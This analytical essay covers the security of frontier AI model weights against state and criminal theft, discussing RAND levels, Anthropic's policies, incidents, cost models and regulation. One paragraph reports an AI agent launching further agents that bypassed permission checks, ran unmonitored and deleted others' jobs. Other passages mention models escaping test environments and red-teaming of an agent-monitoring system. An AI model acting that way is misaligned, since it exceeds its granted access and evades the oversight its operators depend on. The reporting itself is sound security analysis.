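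A leaked assessment can contain information that a company would never publish, and the people who describe it don't have to protect the company's reputation. But the accounts of this one leave out who the assessors were, when they did the work and which measures were missing, so outsiders can't tell whether "slightly below" means unfinished paperwork or an unguarded copy of the weights. RAND also warns that its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so two competent assessors could give the same company different ratings.

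A company that falls short of SL3 may be vulnerable to some criminal syndicates and insiders as well as to states, so the several accounts that describe the companies as safe from ordinary criminals but exposed to states are slightly too generous. Although the rating describes weaknesses, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* points out that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

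The ratings appeared two days after the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. US officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. Limits on outgoing data cannot protect a mathematical discovery because, like other ideas, it takes up too little data.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has its own scale, with names easily confused with RAND's. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard, which has applied to its strongest models since May 2025, is weaker than RAND's SL3 in at least one important respect.

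Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promises strong protection against most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and states using broad, untargeted methods. The promise does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a company could fully meet the policy's ASL-3 standard and still fall short of SL3. The leaked rating is therefore about what one would expect from Anthropic's policy.

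Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic widened the exclusion about a week before it first put the standard into force.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic again placed sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days out of scope, according to ai.rud.is. It added that no leading developer could yet stop them. Its admission about its own defences is credible because it is embarrassing, and it agrees with the leaked rating. Its claim about competitors is weaker evidence because Anthropic can't inspect their systems.

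Besides egress limits, the report's controls include two-person approval for access to the weights, hourly login renewal for privileged cloud accounts, and a rule that only approved software may run. According to the report, protection may get harder because Anthropic is adding computing power at providers whose security varies, and because models' abilities are improving faster than defences.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a company-wide effort that began in early April. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. About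 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and most development of new features stopped. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work.

These changes are substantial, but they also suggest that much remained to be done under ASL-3. When the effort began, the standard had been in force for almost a year, and at least some clusters evidently still allowed outgoing connections by default.

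According to ynet, an Anthropic spokesman said that security work had delayed training of the company's next model by at least six weeks, and that the company had moved dozens of employees to security tasks and tightened restrictions on the computers used for development. The August post mentions no such delay. It describes a freeze of about a month on changes to training environments in April and a pause of several weeks in some higher-risk training during the summer, but Anthropic attributed these mainly to flawed training tasks and the danger of models escaping their test environments. The six-week figure is plausible, but it rests on a second-hand report of the company's own statement, and the length of a delay doesn't show how much harder the weights have become to steal.

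### Failures a company can't see

Even an honest company can report only the failures it has found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an example from the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with outside contractors. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. A fault in a security control could stay hidden in the same way, although these filters are unrelated to weight security.

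In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that could skip permission checks, and nobody was monitoring them. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted many other people's computing jobs, probably by mistake. These agents had an insider's access without anyone having recruited them, and one that quietly copied a file might have gone unnoticed.

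The August report also gives more detail about unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April, apparently the same incident in which hobbyists reached the model through a supplier. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a collection platform and obtained a key to the model. They could have used it for about two weeks before Anthropic found out and, within 90 minutes, cut off the access. Anthropic said that nobody had reached the weights.

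### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Less is publicly known about OpenAI's defences. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had begun blocking outgoing internet connections unless someone explicitly approved them. The newspaper said OpenAI also kept some proprietary technology on offline computers, required fingerprint scans to enter certain rooms and limited which employees could discuss sensitive projects.

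Blocking connections by default controls where data can go but not how much, so a thief who can send files to an approved destination can still steal data. Linwei Ding did something similar when he uploaded Google's files to Google's own cloud service. A company that also limits how much data can leave could catch a large transfer to an approved destination.

Google DeepMind ties its plans to RAND's scale more openly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These are targets, and the document does not rate Google's current defences. Google may be more secure than its competitors because it designs its own chips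 and runs its own data centres, but the December ratings did not cover Google.

SL2 is a low level of security for a dangerous model, since it isn't designed to stop a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee. Recommending it makes sense only if the main worry is a small group with limited skills, or if Google expects its actual security to exceed that minimum.

### Promises that depend on competitors

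Anthropic's earlier policy made a stronger promise than its current one. The company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, it replaced this policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

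Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to this unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its own plan is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and fund "moonshot" research into stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. It had launched those research projects by April 2026.

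Competition is a stronger argument against pausing than against improving security. A company that stops training falls behind, whereas one that protects its weights better keeps an advantage that a thief would otherwise take. Security does slow research, though, and at SL4 it may do so substantially. The public would also remain exposed if a competitor had an equally capable model with weaker protection, because a thief needs only one dangerous model.

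Anthropic also defended the change by citing RAND's judgement that such protection is "currently not possible", according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial version of the company's announcement. RAND was describing SL5, while Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is roughly SL4. RAND doubted that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect any internet-connected system from a determined state, but it did not say that SL4 was impossible.

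Even SL4 would not fully meet Anthropic's goal for models that automate research, which is that no team, "including those backed by top-tier states", should become much more able to cause a catastrophe by stealing weights. RAND designed SL4 to stop such states' routine operations, but a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious candidate for a top-priority operation.

### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

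In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy's promise to protect against corporate espionage teams. His post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, notes that a company's weights are at most as secure as the data centres that hold them, and that Anthropic runs its models on machines belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka thought a senior executive at one of those companies could probably get a corporate espionage team to the machines and extract the weights.

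Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic and Habryka then disagreed about who counts as an insider. Karnofsky took the word to include people outside the company who have authorised access to the weights, and cited a CISA definition. Habryka thought nearly everyone would take it to mean Anthropic's own staff. The policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which Habryka believed would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if it included data-centre employees, whereas he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he had meant authorised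 access to the weights themselves, and that he did not think thousands of people at the partners had it. He could not explain why the policy used the broader wording and said he would push for a clearer version.

They also disagreed about the threat. Karnofsky doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners or that executives would approve such a theft. He worried mainly about terrorists and other small groups, and guessed that people who could log in to the machines without authorised access would find it quite difficult to extract the weights. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. He compared the likely scandal to the one over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which executives had risked for what he considered a smaller reward.

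Habryka has the better reading of the policy. It listed "internal employees" as one group and corporate espionage teams as another, and a reader would not guess that a cloud provider's executives belonged with the employees. Habryka called Anthropic's interpretation a stretch but "not wholly inconsistent". The unclear drafting doesn't prove that anyone could have taken the weights, though. Whether anyone could have depends on how Anthropic encrypts them on its partners' machines and who holds the keys, and neither side presented evidence about this.

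The dispute matters for state espionage even if no cloud provider would steal from a customer. A foreign service could recruit someone at the provider, and a government with authority over the provider could order it to help. Either would gain some of the physical access that criminal groups find hardest to get. Confidential computing would reduce this risk.

### What an independent audit could add

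No independent audit of either company's weight security is public. The closest examples are two outside reviews of other parts of Anthropic's safety work, both of which found problems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on AI automating research in Anthropic's February risk report and saw some non-public material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

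The August report had less outside scrutiny. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, says a trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an external review but had not. The report included a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which raised some real concerns but isn't independent of the company. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for disclosing so much and criticised it for still leaving states out of scope. In December, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, backed giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems to test their models and safeguards, ProtoThema reports.

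An auditor could check facts that neither a leak nor a company's own report establishes, such as how many accounts can read the weights, whether one person can bypass the two-person rule, and whether an egress limit holds when someone tries to break it. The auditor could publish the number of accounts and an overall rating without helping attackers much, but would have to keep unfixed weaknesses confidential.

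Failing an audit would be more conclusive than passing one. If a hired team can steal the weights in a few months, a state almost certainly could too, but a state might also succeed where the team fails, because it has more time, can bribe or threaten employees and may know of flaws that the testers don't. At SL3, RAND already asks for elite outside testers with substantial funding and access to the company's designs and code. Testing SL4 or SL5 properly would probably require people from an intelligence agency, who could try methods that commercial testers have never seen but would have to keep much of what they found secret.

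## How a defender should divide effort between the two threats

A company that can stop most criminals but not a determined state still has to decide where its next dollar should go. Criminals and hobbyists make many more attempts, while a state's attempts are much more likely to succeed. One way to compare them is to estimate the expected loss from each:

expected loss = chance of theft × harm if it happens

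For each kind of attacker and each asset, the company multiplies the chance of a theft by the harm it would cause, then works out how much a proposed defence would reduce the total. Nobody has reliable figures for the chance or the harm, so the example below uses invented ones, but it can still show which assumptions matter most.

### A worked example

Suppose 50 anonymous attackers try to steal a company's model weights each year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and states make two attempts with a 20% chance each. The chance of at least one success is one minus the chance that every attempt fails:

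anonymous attackers: 1 − 0.999^50 = 4.9%

states: 1 − 0.8^2 = 36%

The two state operations are therefore about seven times as likely to produce a theft as the 50 anonymous attempts together.

A gap as wide as 0.1% to 20% is plausible. In announcing its report on weight security, RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur has an under 20% chance of exploiting an existing flaw in a company's machine-learning software, while the most capable state has an over 80% chance. If a theft took four independent, equally difficult steps, the amateur would succeed less than 0.2% of the time and the state more than 40%.

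Suppose the company can buy one of two defences. Better routine security, such as stronger logins and faster patching, cuts each anonymous attacker's chance of success by 90%, but a state's only from 20% to 19%. Isolating the weights with special hardware halves every attacker's chance. The table sets the harm of a state theft at 100 points.

| Defence | Anonymous theft, yearly chance | State theft, yearly chance | Expected loss if both thefts do equal harm | Expected loss if an anonymous theft does ten times the harm |
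|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.9% | 36% | 41 | 85 |
| Routine security | 0.5% | 34% | 35 | 39 |
| Isolation | 2.5% | 19% | 21 | 44 |

Isolation and routine security are equally good defences when an anonymous theft does about eight times as much harm as a state theft. Isolation is clearly better if the two thefts do equal harm, and routine security is slightly better if the anonymous theft does ten times as much. The choice therefore depends heavily on what each thief would do with the model.

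The division of effort also depends on price. If isolation costs ten times as much as routine security, routine security removes about three times as much expected loss per dollar in the equal-harm case, and the company should buy it first. After that, states account for 34 of the remaining 35 points of expected loss, so further spending on defenses against criminals can achieve almost nothing.

### What repeated attempts do to the odds

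If nothing changed for five years, the chance of at least one anonymous theft would reach 22%, and the chance of at least one state theft would reach 89%. If each anonymous attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, it would take about 450 attempts a year to match the 36% annual chance of a state theft, nine times as many as in the example. AI agents could plausibly make that many attempts possible, since a single criminal group has already used them to attack about 30 AI companies in four days.

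All these figures assume the attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. If all 50 attackers try the same stolen password, they all succeed or all fail, and the yearly chance is only 0.1%. Two state operations that depend on the same compromised supplier would have a combined chance of 20% instead of 36%.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose that in nine years out of ten the company has no weakness an anonymous attacker can use, and in the tenth year it has one that gives each attacker a 1% chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1%, and the average yearly chance falls from 4.9% to 4%, but the chance in the tenth year is 39%. A company in this position gains more from finding and fixing such weaknesses quickly than from making a small improvement everywhere.

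Attempts also affect one another, because a failed attack can teach the attacker something or alert the company. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee says a thief may get only one chance, because developers would tighten their security after a theft, though he wouldn't be surprised if there were many chances. Many chances seem more likely when the victim doesn't notice the first theft.

### What each thief would do with the model

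A state would probably keep a stolen model secret. Banerjee argues that publishing the model or selling access to it would let the developer recognise it, and that being caught would harm the state diplomatically. He also doubts that a state like Russia could make money by selling access, because it has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price. The state would gain more by using the model for surveillance, weapons development or AI research.

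An anonymous thief might publish the model, as the people who leaked NovelAI's and Meta's models did, or sell it. Banerjee guesses that another country might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, but he doubts the market is large, because free models may be only a couple of months behind and he expects interest only from countries competing to build the most advanced AI. If one of them bought the model, the anonymous theft would do much the same harm as a state theft.

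Either kind of thief can remove the model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves don't face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give developers a reason to deploy models safely. But a secret theft gives an unrestricted model to one organisation, while a public leak gives everyone copies that nobody can recall, including the states that would otherwise have had to steal the model.

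Banerjee is not concerned about less capable thieves, because he finds state thieves "worse and scarier". He is probably right about a model whose main danger is that it speeds up AI research, because only an organisation with thousands of chips can exploit that ability, and secrecy lets it do so without provoking a response. For a model whose main danger is that it helps amateurs make biological weapons, a public leak looks much worse. A government that used such a weapon would risk its territory and citizens, but one of the thousands of people who download a leaked model may not care about the consequences. A leak does at least warn the developer and the public, who can start preparing. A company should therefore estimate the harm for each model based on what it can do.

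### How chips and age limit the damage

Even a large state may not have enough chips to use a stolen model on the scale its developer does. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If both countries used all their chips to run the same model, China could run only about a sixteenth as many copies. This gap matters a great deal for automated research but very little for planning a single attack.

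*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if developers improve their models mainly by letting them compute for longer on each question, a thief who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for that computing. The computing needed to serve as many users as a leading model has would cost far more than the training did.

Stealing a model also saves less money as the model ages. According to the same paper, the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year as chips and methods improve. A model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $500 million to match after six months and $250 million after a year.

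The value of a stolen model to a Chinese developer depends on how soon the developer could build an equally good one itself. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not distill American models or copy methods that American companies had already proved. Stealing the best American model would therefore save a Chinese developer about half a year. If American companies managed to block distillation and copying, the same theft would save about twice as much time.

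A public leak would also give people access to a model's abilities roughly half a year early. Most Chinese companies publish their best models, so people might have been able to download a model as capable as the leaked American one some months later anyway. The leak would therefore do less harm, but still some, since those six months may be when defenders most need to fix the software flaws that the model can find. This argument would no longer hold if Chinese companies began keeping their most dangerous models private.

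A company can set its egress limit low enough that a model would be outdated by the time a thief had copied all its weights. With a limit of about 1.3 gigabytes a day, sending out the GPT-4 example, compressed to 259 gigabytes, would take 198 days. By then a Chinese developer might have an equally good model of its own, so the stolen weights could be worth much less to it even if nobody detected the theft.

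A popular service can't meet such a limit. If it sends customers 3 terabytes of text a day, and checks on the output still let a thief use 0.5% of that, the thief can take 15 gigabytes a day unnoticed and have the whole compressed file in 17 days. A company could come much closer to the limit with an unreleased model that only its own systems use. Banerjee thinks these models are especially worth stealing if they speed up AI research, so the tightest limits are practical for some of the models that most need them.

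### Why punishment deters them differently

Watermarks are more likely to expose a criminal or a commercial rival than a state, because a state can keep its use of the stolen model secret. Banerjee suggests a simple alternative, though it has the same weakness. The developer could train the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then test a suspicious public service by typing the phrase.

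Prosecution works best against an insider or a criminal within reach of the police. An unknown thief risks prosecution once identified, and every buyer, payment and public post gives investigators another chance to identify them. A state's officers have less to fear because their government protects them, even if investigators know their names. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, calls American prosecutions of suspected spies "fundamentally reactive" because they catch the spy after the theft. He quotes a former FBI director as saying that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours, which suggests that the threat of prosecution had not deterred many people.

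A government can't sanction an attacker nobody has identified. Sanctions may deter a company from using stolen weights if it wants foreign customers, suppliers or investors. An intelligence service has no customers to lose, though its government may care about retaliation or the effect on trade.

A company can also deter thieves by making theft unprofitable. If a gang could sell a stolen model for $100 million but had only a 0.1% chance of getting it, its expected return would be $100,000. That wouldn't justify an operation that cost $1 million, the upper limit of the budget RAND assigns to a criminal syndicate. A state that would save $1 billion in training costs and had a 20% chance of success could expect a return of $200 million on a $10 million operation. The company would have to reduce the state's chance to below 1% to make the theft unprofitable.

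In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage sets a similar goal of making the weights much more expensive to steal than to recreate. But cost may not deter ideological thieves, such as someone who believes that all models should be free. A company has to rely on limiting access to protect against them and against insiders with a grievance.

### Which defence for which asset

Each kind of asset needs a different main defence, because each leaves the company in a different way.

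| Asset | Main defence | Effect on anonymous attackers | Effect on states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Egress limits built into hardware | Stop those who can't stay hidden for long | Slow the theft until the model is out of date or someone notices |
| Petabytes of data | Alarms on the total volume leaving | Catch fast copying | Force a large theft to take months |
| Algorithmic insights | Vetting staff and dividing up knowledge | Reduce accidental and opportunistic leaks | Limit what any one spy can learn |

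An alarm on a company's total outbound data is a poor substitute for a hard limit on how much the machines holding the weights can send. If a company normally sends out 100 terabytes a day and the alarm goes off at 120, a thief who stays just below the threshold can take 20 terabytes a day. At that rate, copying a petabyte takes 50 days and copying 6 petabytes of training video takes 300, but copying the 3.6 terabytes of weights in the GPT-4 example takes less than five hours.

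*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the think tank IAPS consulted 21 experts, describes weights as "uniquely defensible" because, unlike insights, they are too large to memorise or pass on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore suggest that a company that thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights might reasonably aim for level 4 security for the weights and only level 2 for its insights.

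That choice would avoid much disruption. To protect insights, level 2 involves little more than sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it, training staff and handling departures carefully. At level 4, the company divides its knowledge so strictly that no single insider can gather all the insights, and it restricts foreign travel. Level 5 adds on-site accommodation and a ban on remote work.

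The risk of this choice is that a rival that steals a year's worth of better training methods may gain as much as it would by tripling its chips. Brundage accepts this risk because he thinks it would cost too much to protect a large share of these secrets. He argues that they are valuable only to someone with the hardware to use them, and that governments can control hardware more easily than ideas.

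Many measures help against both kinds of attacker, including keeping the weights on fewer systems, giving fewer people access to them and hiring outside testers. RAND said in 2024 that companies had not widely adopted any of its priority measures, but could put all of them in place within a year. Fixing software flaws also helps against both, since any attacker might find them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that figure doesn't show how many an attacker could have used to reach the weights.

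### Who should pay, and whether to require it

The example so far has counted all the harm from a theft, but Nevo argues in a proposal published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that the company would suffer only part of it. For instance, if a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model, intending to use it in wartime, the backdoor would not affect the company's peacetime profits. Nevo also argues that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that spend less.

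Suppose the company bears a tenth of the harm. In the equal-harm example, isolation then reduces the total expected loss by 19 points but the company's own loss by only about two. If isolation costs the equivalent of five points, it is well worth the money for the public but not for the company. This is the best argument for legally requiring or subsidizing isolation, and it holds even if the company's managers are honest and competent.

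Arnold proposes the largest role for government, with three tiers of regulation based on what a model can do, such as plan strategically or act without supervision. Low-risk models would remain unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose and test for risks, and the state would enforce secrecy for their weights and new methods. For high-risk models, he wants government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and laws that treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. He compares the developers of these models to private nuclear facilities and presents the spending as a joint investment by government and industry.

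Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for less than that but more than the transparency rules he proposed in 2025, which Arnold criticised as inadequate. Mathur reports that in an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei called for companies to assess security risks before they train or internally deploy a new frontier model, and for regulators to have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough, and worries that a company could easily game a required risk report.

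Liability works much better for leaks than for secret thefts. People harmed by a published model can try to sue the developer that failed to protect it. If an intelligence service secretly uses a stolen model, its victims may never learn that the model was involved. For state theft, inspections beforehand are therefore more useful than lawsuits afterwards.

Inspectors would need a standard to check against. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that data centres for training frontier models are a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value, and that their likely attackers include states and sophisticated insiders. In August 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft on the subject. The draft proposes basic recommendations, according to the legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), and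 these fall far short of Arnold's military-grade security.

### The objection that security slows research

Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, a rare figure for how much time security takes. According to Mathur, the company moved the start of training from November to January to improve the model's alignment with human values and better protect its weights. It also assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

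Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that outsiders can't check the dates. But Anthropic had already told investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had delayed training by more than a month to protect its weights. The commentary concludes that the training schedule probably did change, because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

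Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so a six-week delay could use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the delay reduces the risk of theft. Suppose it buys the isolation in the example, which cuts the yearly chance of a state theft from 36% to 19%, and that a theft would wipe out the entire lead:

six-month lead: 17% × 26 weeks = 4.4 weeks saved a year

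12-month lead: 17% × 52 weeks = 8.8 weeks saved a year

With a six-month lead, the delay loses more time than it saves in the first year. It makes up the lost time in the second year, provided the defence keeps working and doesn't slow later research. With a 12-month lead, it makes up the lost time in the first year. This calculation counts only the race with China, and any harm from misuse of a stolen model would strengthen the case for the delay.

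Much stricter security could still do more harm than good. Brundage thinks no company could accept a measure that slowed its work by half or drove its researchers to a competitor. He considers it unworkable to require security clearances for everyone at American AI companies, because so many important staff are not citizens. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China. Excluding foreign researchers could give a rival country more knowledge than its spies would have collected. Arnold would require clearances only for work on high-risk models, but most of the best people at leading companies may soon be working on those.

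*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the question of whether strong security could also do harm by preventing other countries from seeing what a developer is doing. A rival that can't see this may assume the worst. Better hardware might reduce this conflict between security and transparency. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware controlling access to the weights could also help countries verify commitments about how a model is used, though they would have to trust the hardware.

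### The objections about cost and futility

Nevo proposes government-owned data centres, run in partnership with companies, that would meet SL5, the level meant to withstand a state's best efforts. They would cost tens of billions of dollars. TIME reported in 2025 that technology companies were investing hundreds of billions in new American data centres, so the secure ones might cost about a tenth as much. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI warned in the same article that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade, so waiting could raise the cost.

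The government could start smaller, with the pilot facilities Nevo proposes. These would run finished models but not train them, and could take in a model if its developer discovered after training that it was dangerous. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for such a site, with strictly separated systems and hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. These facilities wouldn't protect a model during training, when its weights and checkpoints are spread across thousands of machines.

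Nevo argues mainly for having the option to protect these models from states. If the United States decided tomorrow that its security depended on doing so, he writes, it would still be years from being able to. Developing the tools now doesn't slow research, because companies can decide later which ones to use. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, describes a task force of about 40 people that aimed to make SL5 available to American companies within three years, or by about May 2028. Even on that schedule, several more generations of models would appear first.

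Brundage argues that security has protected some very valuable things for decades, including nuclear weapons and the cryptographic keys that secure websites depend on. He is answering people he calls "security doomers", who think the effort is futile because a determined state will always find a way in. He concedes much of their case, since attackers need to succeed only once.

Neither nuclear weapons nor cryptographic keys are very close to AI. Nuclear weapons spend nearly all their time in storage, and a key can sit inside one small device, while a popular model has to run on many chips all day. Keys do show, though, that people can use a secret constantly without being able to copy it, and Brundage wants the same for weights. The data centre he proposes would allow only certain kinds of requests and answers through its cables, up to a daily limit, and nobody could move the weights without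 approval from several people.

A defence can also be worthwhile without being perfect, which weakens the objection that it is futile. In the example, isolation still leaves a 19% chance of a state theft each year, yet it reduces expected loss more than routine security does unless a public leak is about eight times as harmful as a state theft. The case for Brundage's narrower goal is therefore stronger than for Arnold's full programme. Protecting only the weights of the few most dangerous models takes advantage of the weights' size and disrupts fewer people, while making every important method a state secret imposes the greatest burden where the protection is least reliable.
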